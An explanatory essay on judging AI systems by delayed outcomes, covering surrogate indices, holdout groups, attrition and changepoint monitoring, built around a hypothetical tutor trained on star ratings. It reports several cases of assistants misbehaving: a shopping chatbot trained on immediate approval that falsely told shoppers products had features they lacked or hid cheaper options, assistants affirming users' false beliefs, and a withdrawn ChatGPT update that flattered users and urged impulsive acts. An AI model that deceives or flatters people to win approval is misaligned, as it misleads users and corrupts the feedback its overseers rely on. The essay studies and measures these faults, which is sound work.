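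Athey and colleagues tested the method on data from a randomised experiment with a job-training programme at four sites in California. The data followed participants for 36 quarters, or nine years. For Riverside, they set aside the long-term outcomes. For Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, they kept the outcomes but set aside the record of who had received the training. They then predicted the long-term effect in Riverside from early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. With six quarters of data, their prediction came close to the actual effect.

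The prediction was also more precise than the direct measurement. For average employment over the nine years, its standard error was 35 percent smaller, about the same gain as enrolling 2.4 times as many people. The prediction is more precise because the index excludes changes in later employment that are unrelated to the early measurements. However, Sigerson and colleagues warn that the narrow margin of error covers only statistical noise, so the estimate can still be wrong if an assumption is false.

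Job training was probably a favourable case. Employment in the first six quarters is the same kind of outcome as employment in later years, whereas a quiz and an exam can test different skills. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, though somebody has to wait for those results before an index can be added.

### Hidden causes

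Including more early measurements makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise later earnings through social skills as well as test scores. An index built on test scores alone would miss part of the benefit.

But even a complete set of early measures can mislead if a hidden cause affects both those measures and the long-run outcome. For example, students with more free time may practise more and also pass more exams, for reasons unrelated to practice. Past data will then make practice look more useful than it is, and the index will exaggerate the benefit of any change that gets students to practise more. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that a surrogate can fail for this reason even if the whole effect of a change passes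 through it. That work and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) both propose corrections for hidden causes, but these require other assumptions.

A company with a large archive of past experiments could learn the relationship from those instead. The workshop participants preferred this, since randomisation removes the influence of free time on the comparison. But chance differences between groups can create a misleading relationship. Suppose none of the company's past changes had any effect. By chance, some treatment groups will have contained slightly stronger students, who did better on both the quiz and the exam. Plotting the estimated exam effects against the estimated quiz effects across experiments would then show a convincing upward slope. One remedy is to split each experiment at random into two halves and compare the quiz effect in one half with the exam effect in the other. The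 chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, so they no longer produce a slope.

### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

A change can improve a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the United States in the 1980s. Doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The trial enrolled patients after a drug had suppressed their irregular beats, then gave them either that drug or a placebo. According to the main 1991 report on the drugs encainide and flecainide, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug (8.3 percent) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo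 (3.5 percent).

The drugs improved the heartbeats but affected survival in some way that the recorded beats didn't capture. A doctor who checked only the heartbeats would have concluded that the treatment was working.

The same thing can happen to the tutor company. In the example above, the index predicted a gain of 2 percentage points. Suppose the 5 extra quiz points came from drilling students in the kinds of question the quiz contains, and that this drilling doesn't improve their exam results. The 3-point gain from the quiz disappears, the 1-point loss from reduced practice remains, and the pass rate falls. The quiz predicted exam results well among past students because nobody had drilled them for it. Athey and colleagues describe a similar problem with advertisements. Clicks may predict purchases when the ads are informative, but a clickbait ad gets clicks without making anyone interested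 in the product.

This is a serious weakness for outcome monitoring, because the company wants to check the star ratings against a surrogate that may have the same defect. A monthly survey asking students how much they've learned would be a poor choice, because an entertaining tutor that teaches little would probably score well on it too. Even an exam can fail in this way. At the Air Force Academy, an index based on end-of-course grades would have supported the high ratings of calculus instructors whose students did worse in later courses.

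Sigerson and colleagues give an example in which a platform's team finds that activity at seven days predicts activity at 60 days. The team then starts sending users a notification every seven days. Activity at seven days goes up, but it used to predict later activity because interested users came back by themselves. The surrogate fails once the team optimises for it, as an ordinary proxy does.

Surrogates are more useful when they are hard to improve in the same ways as the proxy. Athey and colleagues suggest measuring time spent on the seller's website as well as clicks, and using several tests instead of one. The tutor company could set unfamiliar problems without warning, since the tutor's charm wouldn't help students solve them. Each of these choices depends on a guess about how the tutor might be going wrong, which the company would have to make before seeing the exam results.

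### How often early results mislead

Most workshop participants did not think it was a common problem for short-term and long-term effects to have opposite signs. Microsoft researchers once looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, and found none. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that after the first month, predictions from a surrogate index were statistically indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. But choosing which customers to target based on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

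The largest test is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which covers 200 experiments at Netflix. Decisions based on the index agreed with decisions based on two-month results about 95 percent of the time, partly because few changes had a significantly positive result at two months. Of the changes that the index identified as positive, 79 percent had such a result, and the index identified only 65 percent of all the changes that did. Together these three figures imply that roughly one change in ten had a positive two-month result, so a manager who rejected every change would have agreed with the two-month results about 90 percent of the time. Two months is also shorter than the tutor's six.

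Sigerson and colleagues also collect cases in which the sign did change, three of which appear below.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent users only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group | After a month, most measures of activity were higher, with impressions up about 0.4% | After two years, activity was lower |
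| YouTube gave "trashy" or tabloid-style videos a lower ranking | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in a comparison group |

All three changes altered the quality of what users saw, and the participants named quality as one of the areas where reversals are more common. They also named prices and games that make more money from players but drive them away. A wrong objective is likely to cause harm in these areas, by rewarding something attractive that people later regret or abandon. The low rate of reversals across ordinary product changes, many of which barely affect users, is therefore not very reassuring about a tutor trained on star ratings.

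The evidence on frequency also has gaps. The participants thought published work overstates how common reversals are because reversals make interesting papers. But teams usually end an experiment early if it is going badly, so long-term data on harmful changes are scarce. The later results in the table still measure activity, so they show that the platforms misjudged later use from the early numbers, but not whether users were better off.

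### Keeping a comparison group

The alternative to predicting late outcomes is to wait for them. A holdout is a group that stays on an earlier system, or on none, while everyone else moves to the new one. Its members are chosen at random, so differences in teachers, parents and exam difficulty should affect both groups about equally.

Adding ads to a page of search results brings in more clicks immediately, but if the ads are poor, users gradually learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google described in *Focusing on the Long-Term* (2015) how they used long experiments to separate this slow learning from the immediate effect. In one design, a random group sees extra ads for several weeks while a control group sees the usual number, and then both groups see the same ads. Any remaining difference in how readily people click must come from what they learned earlier. In another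 design, researchers track the learning as it happens. Each day, they compare users who have had the extra ads all along with a new random group who get them for that day only.

The researchers found that users responded to the quality of the ads they had seen and clicked on. Google gave quality more weight in the auction that decides which ads appear, and halved the number of ads in mobile search. The team also used the results of the long experiments to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, so there is some evidence to support using it as a surrogate.

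How long such an experiment has to run depends on how quickly people adapt. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effects in Google's advertising experiments rose steeply and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve. For changes to social media rankings, workshop participants estimated that the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If that effect follows the same kind of curve, the share visible after t days is

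1 − 2^(−t/30).

A one-week experiment would then show about 15 percent of the eventual effect, a two-week experiment 28 percent and a three-month experiment 88 percent. Some effects take longer to appear. In an advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, effects after one year could be more than double those at two months. Researchers also estimated the long-term effects without using the randomisation, and the results were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

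### Missing students

Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but some people then leave the study. Researchers call this attrition, and it distorts the comparison most when the system affects who leaves. Suppose the company assigns 1,000 students to each tutor.

| | Old tutor | New tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Sat the exam | 900 | 800 |
| Passed | 630 | 592 |
| Pass rate among those who sat it | 70% | 74% |
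| Pass rate if every missing student would have failed | 63% | 59% |
| Pass rate if every missing student would have passed | 73% | 79% |

Among students who sat the exam, the new tutor looks 4 points better. If the missing students gave up because they were failing, it is 4 points worse. Without knowing why they left, the company knows only that the true rate is between 63 and 73 percent for the old tutor and between 59 and 79 percent for the new one. These ranges overlap, so the company can't tell which tutor is better. The best remedy is to find the missing students, perhaps through school records.

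A short experiment on a platform includes mostly frequent users and leaves out anyone who doesn't log in while it runs. Its results may not hold for occasional users or for people who join later.

### Keeping the groups apart

The comparison also weakens if the new system influences the holdout group. Students pass on hints to friends, and a teacher who likes one of the new tutor's explanations may use it with the whole class. This contamination usually makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect, good or bad. Assigning whole schools to one tutor or the other reduces it but leaves the company with far fewer independent units to compare.

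The training algorithm can cause contamination too. If it learns from every student's sessions, the holdout's data affect the new tutor. The company could keep the data separate, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that the system in the experiment may then differ from the one users get after launch.

They also list an unsolved problem that matters a great deal for AI systems. Companies often keep updating a product during a long experiment. If the tutor changes every night, the holdout will show how students fared under the whole sequence of versions compared with the old tutor. But the company has to decide about the latest version, and the holdout won't show how that version would do over six months.

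### Withholding a better system

A holdout seems unfair if the new system is better, because some people go without it for months so that the company can learn something. Sigerson and colleagues list this as a drawback of long experiments, along with the engineering work of maintaining an old version. The participants still thought a few such experiments are often worthwhile, because a company can't validate a surrogate without them.

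The objection depends on the company already knowing which system is better. In CAST, the patients who went without the drugs did better. If early ratings are the only evidence for the new tutor, and the company is running the holdout because it doubts those ratings, the students who keep the old tutor may not be losing anything. This reply is weaker when there is independent evidence that the old system does harm. Facebook's experiment left a random group with less protection against clickbait for two years, though the purpose of that protection was clear by then. A company can limit the burden by keeping the holdout small, drawing a new one from each year's students, and ending the experiment if the results become clear early.

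### Can outcomes a year away supply enough feedback?

Holdouts and surrogates help a company judge a system. In 2021, two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, disagreed in part about whether slow outcomes can also help to shape one. They were writing in the comments under Ngo's post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people want. Ngo replied that Christiano had not separated training feedback from the evaluation of systems already in use. Training needs so much feedback that each piece must take very little time and effort to collect. An evaluation can take far more of both, because people need it only to decide whether to keep the system. In the tutor example, stars are training feedback and the exam is an evaluation.

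Ngo thought evaluations would remain much better than training feedback. He expected whole academic disciplines to spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems, but nobody could study each training example that closely. He also argued that a system never trained on these evaluations would have little opportunity to learn to fool them. Another commenter estimated that an evaluation could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a piece of training feedback and still be affordable.

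Christiano expected a much smaller gap. He thought it quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, and he saw a close to even chance that long-term consequences would be too expensive to use in training. He pointed out that if training can handle timescales from one second to one month, it already covers six orders of magnitude, and going from one month to two years adds only about one more. He also argued that developers would keep whichever training methods led to good evaluation results, so the evaluations would shape the systems even if nobody trained on them directly.

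Ngo considered this last influence very weak. He wrote that people make most of their improvements through deliberate design and through trial and error over days or weeks, and that trial and error over a year is too slow to contribute much. Even if developers could train on human judgements after a week and evaluate after a year, Christiano saw a significant chance that they would end up with systems that worked over the year but not indefinitely. By the end he was unsure how much he and Ngo disagreed about the numbers.

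The tutor example suggests that the number of outcomes may matter less than their age. A company with 10,000 students gets thousands of exam results every March, plenty by Christiano's standard, but they all come from students who used earlier versions of the tutor. Christiano suggested using such data to train a model that predicts the evaluation, then using its predictions in training. That model would be a surrogate, reliable only while the new tutor behaved enough like the old ones for comparability to hold. Training on its predictions would also remove the protection Ngo was counting on, because the tutor would then be learning what raises a predicted exam score.

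## What delayed feedback has shown about AI assistants

Ngo and Christiano were arguing about what slow feedback might do in future. By 2026 researchers had some direct evidence on the narrower question of whether later judgements or results expose faults in AI assistants that immediate approval hides. The evidence comes from an experiment with a shopping chatbot, a small field study, an analysis of chatbot logs, a classroom trial and a product update that OpenAI withdrew. In all five, immediate approval or performance looked better than later judgements or results, at least for some users. However, the later evidence usually arrived within minutes or days, much sooner than the tutor's six months.

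### Rating a prediction

A student who rates a tutor right after a session doesn't yet know how the exam will go. If the student cares about passing, the rating is partly a prediction, and the tutor can influence that prediction without teaching anything.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give this problem an exact form. Let U be the total value to a user of what happens after a conversation, counted over N further steps:

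U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^N × r_N.

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the values of each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The foresight value of a conversation is the average U according to the user's beliefs after the conversation. The hindsight value is the average U according to a separate model of the world that doesn't depend on what the assistant said. Both calculations include what the user does afterwards.

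Suppose passing is worth 1 to the student and failing is worth 0. After an honest session, the student has a 70 percent chance of passing and believes so. After a flattering session, the student has a 60 percent chance but believes it is 90 percent. The honest session has the higher hindsight value (0.7 against 0.6), which is based on the actual chance of passing. But the flattering session has the higher foresight value (0.9 against 0.7), which is based on the student's belief, so a tutor trained on foresight value will learn to flatter.

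Feedback after the exam would correct this, but it is slow, and letting people suffer bad outcomes to collect training data is ethically awkward. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model to simulate what the user would probably do and how it would turn out, and an evaluator sees the result before giving feedback. The simulation can help even if it is inaccurate. If the simulator underestimates every student's chances by 10 points, the honest session still scores higher, at 0.6 against 0.5. Flattery doesn't raise the score because it isn't part of the simulator's input.

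This argument has a gap, because the simulator's errors may vary from one decision to another. If the simulator overestimates the value of memorising past papers, a tutor can earn more reward by steering students towards them, without deceiving anyone about their chances. The evaluator in these experiments also saw the conversation along with the simulated result, so a charming conversation could still have had some influence.

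Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback on the first N steps approaches feedback on the complete outcome as N grows. If each step is worth between r_min and r_max, stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

Suppose each step is a month worth between 0 and 1 to the student, and γ is 0.9. The largest possible total is 10. An estimate that stops at six months could be wrong by up to 4.8, and one that stops at two years by up to 0.7. A smaller γ would reduce the maximum error, but only by assuming that people care less about what happens later.

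### Two shopping chatbots

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop. Each shopper needs one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and chooses among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The shopper's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the feature. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best choice scores 1.

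A language model with 70 billion parameters simulated the shopper. It talked to chatbots from two shops and chose the one whose service it preferred, and 10,000 of these choices were used to train a smaller chatbot. In one version of the experiment, the model made this choice right after the conversations. In another, it first learned whether the product it had picked had the required feature. The table gives the results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

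| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose but true utility fell. The chatbot learned to tell shoppers that products had the feature they wanted. In one conversation, it recommended the cheapest television as an 8K model, although the product information didn't specify the resolution. The smaller simulator was less accurate than the large one but did nearly as much good, which supports the claim that a rough simulation can be enough.

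The harm also went beyond shopping, so a company that tracked only its customers' purchases would have missed part of it. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up information, an 8-billion-parameter model's question-answering accuracy fell from 57 to 50 percent after training on immediate feedback in the shop. After training with hindsight, it was 58 percent.

All the earlier feedback came from a language model, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers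 used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that saw only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The second ratings differed by more than a point on a five-point scale, and the chatbot with the higher second rating also had higher true utility.

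People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher first ratings tended to have got better products, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation among users of the other chatbot. A hundred people are too few to rule out a weak one, but the difference fits the earlier point that how well ratings match outcomes depends on the policy. A company that had validated its ratings on the first chatbot could have been badly wrong about the second.

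### What the shoppers didn't learn

The experiment made hindsight unusually easy. Half the participants finished in under five minutes, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and no one received a television. Participants learned the one fact that decided whether their purchase was a success from a source they had no reason to doubt. Outside the experiment, a buyer might never find out that a television lacks 8K resolution, and a student who fails an exam isn't told that the tutor was to blame.

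Even in the simulated shop, hindsight missed some of the harm. Liang and colleagues describe a shopper who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight told the shopper that only the $950 model did. The shopper bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so the outcome gave the shopper no reason to complain. The shopper had spent $180 more than necessary, and true utility was 770/950, or 0.81.

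The chatbot could do this undetected because shoppers found out only about the product they had bought. Liang and colleagues also tried giving the simulated shopper information about every product, which would have revealed the cheaper dishwasher. The tutor company can't do the same for an individual student. A student who passes with 60 percent never learns that a better tutor would have led to 75. A holdout can show this kind of loss across a group, but a satisfaction survey can't, however long the company waits to send it.

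### Second thoughts in everyday use

Outside a laboratory, people may not notice outcomes or connect them with the assistant's advice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, to measure whether people reconsider their ratings of an assistant under these conditions. BITE detects conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics where people often act on the answer, including homework, shopping and travel, and asks for ratings straight afterwards. If the user later opens an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows the conversation again and asks whether the ratings have changed.

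Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, more than two-thirds of them about homework. Of the 182, 71 had both a first and a follow-up rating, an average of 44 hours apart.

| Dimension | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
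| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Most changes were for the worse, including the 15 in harmfulness, where a higher rating means more harm. But the statistical evidence is weak. Only the change in trust has a p-value below 0.05, and five independent tests would produce at least one such result about 23 percent of the time even if nothing had really changed.

All 29 changes in clarity were downward, but the p-value was 0.068. It would have been far lower if the changes had come from 29 unrelated people, so the test probably treated each participant, rather than each conversation, as one observation. That would be sensible, since one disappointed person can lower many ratings, but it leaves at most eight observations.

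Interviews with the participants are more informative about why opinions changed. One had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence, then lowered the rating after a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the same subject. Some participants described trying out code or a recipe, but others had checked the answer against another source. Checking doesn't require waiting for an outcome, and somebody could have looked up the workplace policy on the first day.

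Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no objective measure of how things turned out, so they couldn't tell whether the second ratings were more accurate than the first. A related email doesn't show that the user took the advice or that the advice had any effect. The extension may also have changed people's opinions by asking for them. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more aware that the chatbot tended to affirm whatever they said. Any monitoring scheme that depends on asking users to think again can therefore create some of the dissatisfaction it records.

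### Users who never find out

People can revise their opinion of an assistant only if they notice that something has gone wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which they might not notice. The study covered 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user: by distorting the user's beliefs about reality, by replacing the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or by handing the AI a decision or action that ought to express the user's own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user truly values or does next. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each relevant conversation from none to severe. On a test set, over 95 percent of its grades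 were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. In these, Claude had usually agreed with something the user already believed, such as being the target of a conspiracy, and had less often made something up. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent, or roughly 720 and 270 of the 1.5 million. These are probably underestimates, since many people who regret taking advice won't return to the same conversation to say so.

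Sharma and colleagues measured approval in a different sample, made up of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the sample as a whole. If Anthropic had trained Claude to earn more thumbs-up, such conversations might have become more common.

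Among users who had gone further, approval was well below average where they appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. In typical cases of the former, people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. Approval was above average, however, where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of the belief, and most showed no regret.

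So people who act on bad advice don't generally come to disapprove of it. Even the low approval among people who regretted their actions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sharma and colleagues used expressions of regret as one sign of distorted actions. This method was likely to select unhappy users, and it would often have missed people who acted on bad advice and remained pleased with it.

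The comparison has other weaknesses. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Users also choose whether to rate, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Still, approval was no lower for disempowering conversations than for others, which suggests that users don't generally dislike them.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether this approval carries over into training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. This was a reward model trained on comparisons to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When it had more replies to choose from, the share of disempowering replies among its choices changed little. Using the preference model was therefore less harmful than relying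 on raw thumbs ratings from users might have been, but it didn't correct the problem.

The rated interactions also come close to a year of outcome monitoring. The share with disempowerment potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new models caused the rise or whether the people giving ratings had changed or become more willing to discuss personal problems. Because the increase also continued gradually over several months, a monitoring team couldn't have safely concluded from it that the new models had a faulty objective.

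The findings on false beliefs are the most worrying part of the study for the tutor company. A student who leaves a session with a mistaken idea of how to solve an equation may remain pleased with the tutor for months. If the company asked for a second rating before the exam, that student might give five stars again because they hadn't yet discovered the mistake.

### Testing people without the assistant

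An exam can show that something is wrong even when the student hasn't noticed. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, students with an ordinary chatbot did better than others during practice but worse on the exam. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. It covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions and included students from about fifty classrooms in the ninth, tenth and eleventh grades.

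The two results are compatible because the practice grades measured what students could do with a chatbot, and the exam measured what they could do alone. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the results suggest that students with the ordinary chatbot depended on it to solve the problems and didn't learn the underlying concepts well enough. Practice grades are a reasonable guide to learning when students work by themselves, but the chatbot let them raise their grades without learning.

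The second tutor, which gave hints, raised practice grades even more but left exam results about the same as without AI, so a gap between practice and exam results can appear without any harm. A company that expected learning to rise in line with practice grades would have found a very large shortfall, larger than the first tutor's, and might have concluded that the second tutor was worse. Yet only the first tutor's students did worse on the exam than students who had no AI. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the company also has a comparison group.

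One objection is that the exam was the wrong test. These students will probably have AI for the rest of their lives, so what they can do with it may matter more than what they can do without it. One reply, from PsyPost, is that chatbots often produce false information and people need some expertise to recognise it. Hamsa Bastani also told Knowledge at Wharton that students who rely on such tools may never build the skills to use them effectively. Someone who still thinks the exam was the wrong test would choose a different outcome measure and might regard the ordinary chatbot as a success. The trial can't settle this disagreement, which is about what the intended outcome should be.

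Of the five cases, this trial is the strongest evidence that an AI assistant can raise a short-term score and lower a real result. It was randomised, involved nearly a thousand students, and measured performance instead of opinion. But it covered only four sessions, so it can't show what happens over a school year. The trial shows that practice grades would be a bad objective for a tutor, but since nobody had trained either chatbot to raise them, it doesn't show what a tutor trained that way would learn to do.

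### A fault found within days

OpenAI's withdrawn update is the only one of the five cases in which a developer used approval in training a widely used product and then had to deal with the consequences. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's April 2025 update combined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal with other changes, including some to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that users' votes probably made the shift towards flattery larger, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

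Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour:

- Its standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- In the A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one, people seemed to like it.
- Some of the experts who tried it by hand thought that it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery.

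None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. The company chose the numbers over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

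The fault was found too quickly for any long-run metric to help. Readers could see from the replies alone that the model was agreeing too much, without knowing what later happened to users. Wider use also gave OpenAI much more evidence than the A/B tests had. OpenAI hasn't identified which signal was decisive, so we can't tell from this case whether complaints, conversations or changes in use were the most valuable. The case does show that user feedback can both cause a fault and help reveal it. Counting a thumbs-up as reward pushes the model towards agreement, but a person reading the feedback can ask why users are responding that way.

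It was also lucky that the fault was obvious. If the update had made the model only slightly more agreeable, the A/B tests would probably have looked just as good, and the experts might have noticed nothing. The conversations Sharma and colleagues studied are closer to this second case, since people approved of them and such conversations continued to appear for a year.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in how it uses feedback. This should help with advice that people come to regret. It would do less for a user who adopts a false belief and remains grateful for it, or for one whose preferences the model has changed. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and neither measure depends on users' later satisfaction.

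### Comparing the evidence

| Case | When the later evidence arrived | What the later evidence was | Did training on approval produce the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Within minutes | A fact about the product, then a second rating | Yes, in simulation and with simulated feedback |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | After about 44 hours | A second rating | Not tested |
| Sharma and colleagues | Later in the same conversation | Signs of regret or false belief | Not established |
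| Bastani and colleagues | After the practice problems | An exam without AI | No, nobody trained the chatbots on practice grades |
| OpenAI | Within two days of the full launch | Early use, internal signals and users' feedback | Probably in part |

The hypothesis is that training on stars will make the tutor worse at teaching and that exam results will reveal this. Liang and colleagues give the best support for the first claim, because they changed the feedback while keeping the task the same and found a large difference in true utility. Their setting was artificial, but the withdrawn ChatGPT update suggests that something similar can happen in a real product. Bastani and colleagues give the best support for the second claim, because their exam showed a loss that practice grades had not. Nobody in these five cases trained a system on approval and then measured a real outcome months later,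 which is what the tutor company proposes to do.

New information also mattered more than time in these cases. Shoppers changed their minds when they learned what they had bought, and the participant with the workplace policy did so when a colleague offered a correction. Users who adopted a false belief had time to act on it and still approved, because they had not learned it was false. Much of the information that mattered was available from the start. Liang and colleagues had the product details before anyone went shopping, and OpenAI could have tested for flattery before the launch.

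Some outcomes have no such shortcut. No document available to the company in September can show whether a student will still understand algebra in March, because that depends partly on what happens in between. Outcome monitoring is most useful for results of this kind, and these five cases provide the least evidence about them.

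## How long detection takes and what the delay costs

When results depend on what happens in the months after a session, the company has to wait for them and then decide whether a bad week reflects a real change or just chance. Suppose the tutor now takes on 1,000 new students every week, each sits the exam 26 weeks later, and 80 percent normally pass. Even if nothing changes, a week's pass rate will fall to 78 percent or lower by chance about three times a year. The company would waste a lot of effort if it investigated every such week, but it might miss a real fall to 78 percent if it ignored them all.

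Statisticians call this problem changepoint detection. A popular book by the mathematician Gary Lorden and Keith Devlin defines it as determining that "a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations" (quoted in Bartroff and Tartakovsky, *Beyond boundaries*, 2024). *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies changepoint detection to language models in use, where the prompts, the model, its tools or its users may change.

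### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A statistical test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm has that chance each time the company runs it. If the company tests each week's results separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93 percent.

Testing all the data so far, instead of each week separately, still produces too many false alarms if the test is repeated. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated up to 1,000 observations from an unchanging source and set the false-alarm rate at 10 percent. A standard test kept to that rate when they ran it once. When they reran it as new data came in, the share of simulations with a false alarm soon rose above 10 percent. Each rerun is another opportunity for an extreme result to occur by chance, and the company stops at the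 first one.

This mistake is apparently common in AI monitoring. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied monitoring that uses a language model to grade another system's answers and rechecks its grades against human grades each time a new human grade arrives. With a test at the 5 percent significance level over a rolling window, this method raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the streams in which nothing had changed.

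One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks, with 2.5 percent for the first, 1.25 percent for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent. But the tenth check would be allowed only about 1 in 20,000, so only a very large fall would trigger it. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried a division in which the allowances shrink more slowly and found that it still lost a lot of power, because the method doesn't account for the checks sharing most of their data.

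### Adding up the evidence

The simplest alarm designed for continuous use is the Shewhart chart, which factories use for quality control. It compares only the latest measurement with a fixed limit, so ten slightly low weekly measurements in a row raise no alarm, even though together they are strong evidence of a fall.

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. Each result changes the total by the logarithm of a ratio: how likely that result is if the change has happened, divided by how likely it is if it hasn't. For a fall from 80 to 78 percent, the steps are

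- for a pass, ln(0.78/0.80) = −0.025;
- for a failure, ln(0.22/0.20) = +0.095.

The total never goes below zero. If W is the total and ℓ is the latest step, the rule is

new W = max(0, old W + ℓ),

and the company raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. If the first five students pass, fail, fail, pass and fail, W goes from 0 to 0.095, 0.191, 0.165 and 0.261. While the true pass rate is 80 percent, the average step is slightly negative, so W keeps returning to zero. At 78 percent the average step is positive, and W rises by about 1.2 a week. The floor at zero matters because it prevents years of good results from building up a reserve that a later decline would have to use up.

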